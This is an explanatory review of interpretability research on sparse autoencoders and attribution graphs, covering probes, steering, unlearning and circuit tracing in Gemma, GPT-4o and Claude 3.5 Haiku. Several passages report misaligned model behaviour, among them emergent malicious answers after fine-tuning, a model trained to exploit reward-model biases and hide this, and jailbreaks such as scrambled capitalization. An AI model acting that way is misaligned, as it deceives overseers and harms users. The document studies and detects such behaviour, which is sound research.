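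Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show that features from trained networks are meaningless. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few. In the trained ones, features responded to a wider range of tokens the deeper the layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. The average score couldn't distinguish a detector for "Tuesday" from one for errors in computer code. The results undermine claims that rest on such scores alone, but not the experiments in which Anthropic turned a feature up and Claude's behaviour changed to match the feature's label.

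*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared fully trained autoencoders with partly randomised ones, leaving the language model intact. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

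The comparison is less damning than it looks, because a cosine of 0.8 still lets the directions change substantially during training. A direction that moves that far from its starting point can gain a cosine of 0.6 with almost any target, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 and the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning the directions therefore mattered, though the frozen versions still did better than one would hope.

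### Which of these problems better autoencoders can fix

Shrinkage is the clearest case of progress. The gated design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues removed most of it, and later designs are also less prone to it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, accepts that such changes can reduce shrinkage. But it treats whether sparse autoencoders recover a model's true concepts as a separate question, which remains in doubt even when feature strengths are estimated correctly.

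Artificial data can help separate the two, because researchers can build it to satisfy the method's assumptions exactly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four modern types of autoencoder on data built from 3,200 known features, each a single direction in a 100-dimensional space. It gave each type the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. When all the features were equally common, the type that keeps a fixed number of features for each input recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance.

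The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in language. All four types of autoencoder now explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The researchers present this as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. None of its 200 autoencoders recovered all 256 true features, and together they made only 215 of 51,200 possible matches, although their reconstruction error was close to the minimum.

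Every true feature in the *Sanity Checks* data was a single direction, so curved representations can't explain these failures. They come from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features and gives little reward for recovering rare ones. This looks like an engineering problem that a better objective, or training that takes much less compute, could help solve, and the 99.9% result shows that recovery is possible under good conditions. The uneven damage that errors do is probably an engineering problem too, as is the failure of automated scores to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

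It is less clear whether absorption can be fixed. The sparsity penalty causes it, so a different objective might avoid it, and Chanin and colleagues suggest objectives that allow for hierarchies among features. But sparsity is also the method's only criterion for choosing between perfect reconstructions. If the sparsest description of "short" is the wrong one, researchers need other evidence of which description the model uses.

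Curved features and disagreement between training runs raise deeper doubts. A bigger dictionary divides a curved feature into more pieces, with no natural stopping point, and Paulo and Belrose found that bigger dictionaries from different training runs agreed with each other less. The complete list that Elhage and colleagues had in mind requires that each feature on it be real and that there be a fact about which features belong on it. Neither result gives much reason to think there is such a fact.

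## Did the features beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

A dictionary of features can be useful even if it is incomplete and a second training run would produce a different one. In 2025 several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice, largely because the usual scores could not show whether the method worked. Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers had been improving reconstruction at a given sparsity. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who led one of the tests, wrote that newer autoencoders were better at reconstruction but not clearly better at practical tasks such as detecting a concept in text.

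Casper had asked for tests of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for them in March 2025. The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with something as hard as noticing that a model is faking good behaviour, they should already help with some easier task. It said the task should be one that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and that the comparison should be with carefully developed simpler methods.

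### Harmful requests in new disguises

In the DeepMind work, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. The label applies to the request, so a prompt counts as harmful even if it tricks the model into complying. Their 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests from an existing collection with everyday instructions. They wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, instructions designed to get past a model's safeguards, for example by having it play a character. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.

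The most important test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with two jailbreaks and two harmless disguises that had not appeared in training. The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage here. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts, whereas a probe restricted to a few features should have to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, which ought to carry over to new prompts.

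A linear probe detected harmful prompts better than probes that used the autoencoders' features. Its AUROC (the share of harmful–harmless pairs that it ranks correctly) was 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single feature could not fit even the training prompts. One that used about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

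The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which contain everything the autoencoder kept. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, where the probe ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly instead of about one in a thousand. Some of the information that still worked on new jailbreaks was therefore in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

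Smith and colleagues offered several explanations and guessed that more than one was true. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, which would be a serious problem for the method because people want to detect things like harmful intent. Or the model may represent it simply, but the autoencoder learns it badly or lacks a direction it needs, which better training might fix. The dictionary may also contain features for accidental patterns as readily as for meaningful ones, in which case using only a few features would not prevent reliance on accidental patterns.

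Sparse autoencoders did help with one thing, finding a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before training any of the probes, so the linear probe could not learn that questions are harmless, which made it harder for the sparse autoencoders to beat.

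The team then announced that it was deprioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, which aims to understand and improve the method itself, "for the moment". It kept them as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour in models. It planned to work instead on comparing models with one another, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. It thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but it did not think them useless and was open to returning to them. The probing result alone would not have changed its mind. It gave more weight to the fact that other groups had also looked for tasks on which features beat simpler methods and had found few, mostly narrow ones such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text searches. Google DeepMind still released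 Gemma Scope 2 that December, the same month its interpretability team set out a broader change of strategy.

### 113 classification tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks, reducing the risk that the results depended on one task that suited them badly. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had run on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball, or whether one sentence followed logically from another. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

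Anyone who trains probes on many autoencoders and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the researchers imagined a practitioner choosing among five standard methods, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on data set aside for choosing, and only then sees the test score. The researchers then added sparse autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether test scores rose. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

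Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because with enough good data an ordinary probe has little need of help. They therefore made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they changed | Effect of the autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | As few as 2 training examples, up to 1,024 | No average gain |
| Imbalance | From 5% to 95% of examples had the property | No average gain |
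| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, on 8 tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

One failure on the shifted data involved a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. Evidently not every feature works across languages as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did.

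Several early gains disappeared under closer inspection. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that features made slightly better classifiers than raw activations when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method raised the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but their ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's ordinary probes had also used the whole prompt, but by taking the highest value of each number in the activation. This works poorly because a single number, unlike a feature, usually has no meaning of its own.

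The features also exposed faults in datasets, but logistic regression exposed the same faults when properly examined. One feature fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset labelled as correct. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority disagreed with the dataset's label in 25% of cases. Another feature showed that, in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The grammar feature did classify the mislabelled sentences much more accurately than logistic regression.

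Kantamneni and Engels wrote that "we really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative method. They still found the features more convenient, because labels and tools for browsing them already existed. They also suspected that their simpler way of finding faults would miss a pattern that was only the second or third most important in the data.

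Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reached a more favourable result at OpenAI. They used GPT-4o's activations to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They recommend autoencoder probes over ordinary ones when no extra computing power is available while the model is running. When some was available, it worked better to append a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activations that follow. The autoencoder probes generalised worse than ordinary ones in two of four tests on unfamiliar data. The ordinary probes read the last token, so part of the autoencoder probes' advantage may be the same one that shrank in the study of 113 tasks.

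A later control further weakens the case for using features as classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared probes limited to five features each. Probes built on autoencoders with parts frozen at random settings trailed those built on fully trained autoencoders by only 3 to 8%.

### Steering a model and making it forget

Golden Gate Claude had suggested that features might be useful for controlling a model as well as interpreting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models with 500 concepts. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was.

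The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down sharply. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, while 2, 0 and 2 give zero. Golden Gate Claude would have scored zero for an answer that described the bridge and ignored the question. The benchmark also tested detection, scored by AUROC.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
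| LoRA, a standard low-cost form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Casper had doubted that features would adapt a model better than standard, efficient fine-tuning methods. In AxBench, LoRA, one such method, scored almost four times as high as the features. A very simple method, taking the difference between two averages, also beat the features at both detecting concepts and steering the model to produce them. But the features steered better than a linear probe, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept may be poor for producing it.

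The test concepts came from the published labels of the autoencoders' own features. This should have helped the autoencoders, since the dictionary had a feature for every concept. But an AI had written the labels, and they often described single words where the feature stood for something more abstract. Wu and colleagues accepted that bad labels were partly to blame for the autoencoders' poor scores. The table supports this for detection, where choosing the feature from labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but doing so did not improve steering.

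In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better feature labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, and matched each feature to the tags its firing best predicted. They kept the strongest matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose with the simpler labels.

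Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that this is a partial rebuttal. They compared their features with a LoRA score measured on different concepts, and they tested only topics for which the dictionary had a well-matched feature. Someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept cannot choose the concept by how well a feature matches it. Jørgensen and Hansen described steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and thought it less useful in a product than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

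The features did no better at removing knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. To rule out lucky guesses, they used only multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model.

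Switching a relevant feature off had no noticeable effect, so the researchers had to force it to a negative value, which it never takes by itself. In one case, they pushed a feature for evolution and natural selection down to about −20 on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model went from over 99% confidence in the right answer to over 99% confidence in one wrong answer, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge would be expected to guess.

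By intervening on 10 or more features at once, Farrell and colleagues suppressed about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method did. Their method did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as geography, but less to its prediction of ordinary web text. In one of the two models, random directions worked as well as the features' own directions, as long as they were applied whenever the biology features fired, so the autoencoder had served only as a detector there. The method changes only activations, so the knowledge stayed in the weights.

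### Looking for what nobody had named

In all of these tests, a person names a concept and the method then has to detect, add or remove it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts nobody has specified and are the wrong tool for these tasks. They think the poor results were predictable, because a reconstruction cannot hold more information about a text than the activation it copies, and because language models are trained to follow prompts.

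Their main example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have an AI describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protest attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas or sorting the headlines by topic, and human raters found them more helpful. Unreliable features do less harm here than when a feature is itself the detector, where its mistakes directly affect the result, because researchers can label the headlines afresh and test each hypothesis without the autoencoder.

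Peng and colleagues draw a real distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones, but it does not explain every result. Spotting the stray question marks and full stops was also a discovery, and simpler methods could do it too. The headline study also examines texts rather than the model that reads them, so it provides little evidence about whether features make AI safer.

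OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is closer to that question. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without disclosing the flaws, and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, and investigated why the behavior spread.

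Wang and colleagues took an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training. They kept the 1,000 features whose activation had grown most, turned each one up in the original GPT-4o, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. The strongest, which they called the toxic persona feature, activated on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Turning it up made the original model malicious, and turning it down suppressed the behaviour in the retrained models. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

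This suggested an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, including villains. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens the villain character, and the model shows more of that character's other behaviour too. Someone building a probe would probably have looked for insecure code or bad medical advice, and would have had no particular reason to look for villains.

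The feature also became more active before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the test first picked up a problem at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored zero for misalignment on the same test.

Wang and colleagues wrote that sparse autoencoders had led them to their finding faster than simpler ways of finding directions, and that the work had raised their opinion of the method, but they gave no measured comparison. They also called it a relatively easy case, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that provoked it, and were comparing two models separated only by a brief round of training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites 2025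 work in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction in their activations, so there was more than one way to reach the finding. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reuses OpenAI's method with a useful control, comparing the misaligned model with one trained on harmless data from the same field so that features that shift merely because of the subject matter cancel out.

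Few studies directly compare features with other methods on discovery tasks, and their results disagree. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used features to find how different models' answers to the same prompts differ. It reports finding larger differences, at lower cost, than two methods in which a language model reads the answers and lists the differences. Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a feature-based method with one built on a language model and found the language-model method competitive. The advantage for features had again narrowed when someone worked on the alternative, this time on a kind of task that was supposed to suit features.

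### What the tests refuted

Tests from 2024 to 2026 refuted one version of the usefulness claim, that the features of current autoencoders are the best tool for working with a concept someone can already name. A simpler method was usually as good or better at detection, steering and forgetting, and it often needed much less compute. Most of the evidence comes from models with 9 billion weights or fewer. A better kind of autoencoder could still change the result, although Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement.

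The same experiments gave encouraging results for reading activations in general. Despite Olah's doubts about probes, DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful requests disguised in ways absent from its training data, once the team had cleaned the data. Smith and colleagues thought such probes could already monitor frontier models with little compute.

The strongest argument for features is still that they can help people discover problems, especially dangers that nobody knows to probe for. Companies have since used features in audits of deployed models. In OpenAI's study, Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using only the training data, without the questions that had provoked the bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had grown most, so a person reading through those 100 might have noticed it. But the next step, finding out which of them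 cause harm, had relied on knowing what harm to look for, and the researchers did not know how well it would work without that.

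## What have attribution graphs explained, and what have they not?

The circuit claim goes beyond identifying features, such as Claude's feature for Texas, and holds that the connections between features explain what the model does. Before 2025 the best evidence for this came from very small models or from tasks researchers had already studied closely, such as completing the sentence about Alice and Bob. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers that together tested the claim on a commercial model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a way to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others while a model produced one particular output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model, released in October 2024.

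### Drawing a graph

Sparse autoencoders do not suit this job well, because they only copy. Researchers can use one to list the features before a perceptron step and another to list those after it, but the step itself stays as opaque as before. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a transcoder, a network that receives the perceptron's input and has to predict the perceptron's output, again using only a few active features. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted output of that layer's perceptron and every later one. The prediction for layer 3, for example, is

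ŷ₃ = D₁₃f₁ + D₂₃f₂ + D₃₃f₃

where f₁ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer 1, and D₁₃ holds the directions in which those features write at layer 3.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers at once, make the graphs shorter because models often strengthen the same feature layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

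Ameisen and colleagues swap every perceptron in a model for a transcoder's predictions and call the result a replacement model. Their best one for an 18-layer research model gave the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because they kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Their 30-million-feature transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the 11.5% for the research model.

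A substitute whose output differs from the original's this often is a poor basis for explaining any single answer, so the researchers patch it separately for each prompt. At every layer they add back the exact difference between the perceptron's real output and the substitute's prediction. The graph shows this difference as an *error node*, which nobody can interpret. They also hold fixed the attention pattern from that prompt and the factors that rescale activations between steps. The patched model then gives exactly the original's output, but this match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the patched model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is exact at that point and gets worse farther away.

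With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is its strength multiplied by a weight. The weight measures how closely the direction that the first feature writes lines up with the direction that the second one reads, after attention has carried it from word to word. The influences on a feature add up to its input, and the feature switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives the following (the numbers are invented):

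| Source | Strength | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "State" feature | 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| "Capital" feature | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Error node | | | 0.7 |
| Total | | | 3.8 |

The graph then implies that halving "Dallas" leaves 2.6, enough to keep "Texas" on, while removing it leaves 1.4, which is not enough. The graph doesn't show where the 0.7 comes from.

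Even a short prompt can produce millions of such links. An algorithm keeps the nodes and links that contribute most to the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and lowers the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it, then manually group features that play the same part, because no automatic grouping worked well enough.

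The result is a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test whether it also holds for the original model, researchers turn a group of features up or down in that model and compare the effect with what the graph implies.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have inferred Texas first and then its capital, or memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph shows that it did both. It contains the chain that Amodei described, through "Texas" to "Austin", and also direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin". The word "capital" works through a separate group of features that push the model to name some capital.

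When Lindsey and colleagues pushed the "Dallas" group below zero, the "Texas" group weakened, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. Back in the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised association between Dallas and Austin cannot produce that answer. The same swap worked with places other than American states, though some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit the circuit less naturally.

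Changes in the model's answer are the best evidence in both papers, and some of the other checks are weaker than they look. To edit a cross-layer feature, the researchers hold a range of layers at chosen values, which forces the effects on other features in that range to agree with the graph's direct links. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes part of the agreement trivial, and they give most weight to the effects on output, which the procedure does not guarantee. The researchers also usually tried several ranges and reported the one with the largest effect.

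### Rhymes, sums and three languages

In a poetry experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line had begun, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the last word and then choose a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a "green" feature from another poem, the line ended in "green", but only if they injected it at the line break. Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended on the injected word 70% of the time.

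"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either Claude 3.5 Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and researchers cannot tell which from the attribution graphs.

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two main routes. One estimated the answer at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which means the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the estimate only has to be right to within about five. Suppressing the feature for the 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. But suppressing the feature for the 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warned against reading too much into such patterns.

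When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but they found no such procedure in the graph. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active outside explicit arithmetic, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The volumes count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

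In the third case, the researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that the three graphs seemed to share, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in whichever language it was asked. The edit worked only at about four times the features' natural strength, so the model was operating under unusual conditions. The shared features also pushed more directly towards English words than towards French or Chinese ones.

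*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also examines a case more relevant to safety, a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, and to conceal this. The model's training had included invented documents describing research on these biases. One feature, which in ordinary text fired almost only on mentions of that research, was active in all 100 short conversations tested with the assistant, whatever their topic. When the same 100 questions appeared outside a conversation, it fired on only one. To exploit one of the biases, the model followed requested poems with an unrequested rhyme about writing them. Suppressing the features for the biases cut the probability that the model began such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

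In an example of a different bias, the model answered "chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, an answer its training had rewarded. The attribution graph showed only a weak route from the features for the biases to this answer. Ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, had more influence, so training may also have taught the model a general habit of adding chocolate to recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

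### Three prompts in four

Lindsey and colleagues chose the paper's examples from their successes. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even then they had captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Where the method works, they write, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though experiments take longer. At that rate, explaining a thousand answers would take one person six months to a year of full-time work, not counting any checking.

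Most of the failures have known causes, and the most serious is that the method holds attention fixed. The graph therefore includes the information that attention moved, but not why attention moved it from those positions. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph attributes the answer "Sally" to the earlier occurrence of "Sally", which is correct but doesn't show how the model picked that word out of the others. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already explained this selection in tiny models in 2021, through induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues call the gap something of a regression.

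Another difficulty is that the graphs include only active features, but sometimes the absence of one matters. Haiku has "can't answer this question" features that are on by default and that familiar names switch off. A familiar name can switch them off even when the model lacks the relevant fact, and the model then gives a made-up answer. Explaining that answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off, but they are among tens of millions of inactive features. The researchers found the right ones by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin. This method works for someone who already suspects what is missing, but a main attraction of the graphs was that they required no such hypothesis.

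Error nodes can also keep a graph from explaining a model's behavior. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software, with the capitalization scrambled to get past its safeguards. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse. Safety teams would want to understand such unusual inputs, but a transcoder will generally do worst on them because they least resemble its training text.

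A graph also explains only one answer to one prompt. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve, because each feature for saying "during" covered only some contexts. Two graphs can therefore contain the same mechanism in different features, and comparing them would not reveal this. In principle the transcoder's weights connect features in the same way for every prompt, but many of the strongest connections join features that are never active together, so they have no effect. Filtering these out by how often features fire together helped somewhat, but it also removed cases in which one feature prevents another from firing.

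Arithmetic was the main exception, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature fired. Even there, they found that they had mislabelled several features when they had only ordinary text to go by. For example, a feature they had labelled "the answer ends in 5" was actually for adding 6 and 9. Labels for vaguer concepts, such as a reason to refuse, are presumably even less reliable.

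### Why attention looks where it does

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) dealt with part of the attention problem. An attention layer has many *heads*, each of which scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one. The score is the product of one quantity computed from the current position and another computed from the earlier position. If each activation is a sum of features, the score can be expanded into a sum with one term for every pair of features, one from each position. A hundred active features at each position make 10,000 pairs per head, but a few often dominate.

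In the Aunt Sally example, the pairs matched features at the second "Aunt" used to find a name, particularly an aunt's or uncle's, with features marking "Sally" as such a name. When Kamath and colleagues removed those "Sally" features in the relevant heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. For this to work, they had to edit between 3% and 10% of all heads, because other heads compensated when they edited only a few.

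The extension explained part of how a model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B. The new graph shows attention heads responding to a feature that marks correct answers, and moving that feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice. Error nodes still hid how the model worked out which option was correct.

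When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some of its attention heads attend when the object and the colour fit together, and others when they clash. It does not seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, as the researchers had guessed it would. Editing "yellow" into "red" within those heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 is 23. For this extension, the team went back to sparse autoencoders at every layer to keep track of which head did what. As a result, the influences that pass through perceptrons are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

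Anthropic used this in November 2025 in a short study of how Haiku withholds answers. The study relied on pairs of features in attention and on crosscoder features, another kind of dictionary feature, rather than on the March graphs. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they put a sentence before each question suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, Haiku answered 62 correctly (48.1%).

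Researchers tested three explanations and found support for one. Features for refusing and redirecting, at the position where the model answers, interacted with features for harm in the question. This made the attention heads that normally pick out the right answer attend to it less. Turning down just one of the refusal features brought accuracy back to 93%. Another explanation was that the model had come to believe the wrong answer, but the feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. The third was that the model looked at the right answer and reversed it at the last moment, which didn't fit because those heads no longer reliably attended to the right answer.

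A model that deliberately chose the wrong option would score near zero, whereas 48.1% is about what guessing gives. This fits the researchers' account, in which attention became muddled between the two options. They acknowledge gaps in that account. Turning down the harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably help, although turning it up on the wrong one restored accuracy to 81%, and uninterpreted errors also interact with the refusal feature. They also don't know how the mechanism arose, though the model answered all 129 correctly under the same pressure before it was trained as an assistant. The work was a preliminary note on one artificial setting, but it is a good example of what the circuit claim promised, because the explanation ruled out rival explanations and led to a small, specific change that worked.

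Anthropic's most recent work on attention is more cautious. In *HeadVis* (May 2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knows how to break an attention layer into simple features as transcoders do for multilayer perceptrons. They released a tool for examining individual heads over a wide range of text, and it revealed complications in Haiku's line-breaking circuit, which Gurnee and colleagues had already studied closely. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this circuit particularly elegant because attention rotates the model's running character count against the line length to detect when a line is nearly full.

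One of the attention heads that measure line width also joins the two tokens into which the tokenizer splits years such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. The features that explained individual examples suggested a rule covering the years 1000 to 1999, and none of those explanations pointed to an earlier cutoff. But when Luger and colleagues tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

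To test another head, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country when one did not. As predicted, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities in 98% of the sentences. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and they concluded that they had explained part of what the head does with places.

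### Outside Anthropic

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic open-sourced the method, with a library for popular open models and a website run by Neuronpedia. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme with leading the work. In August Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, with researchers at Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, reviewed developments since the release. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site.

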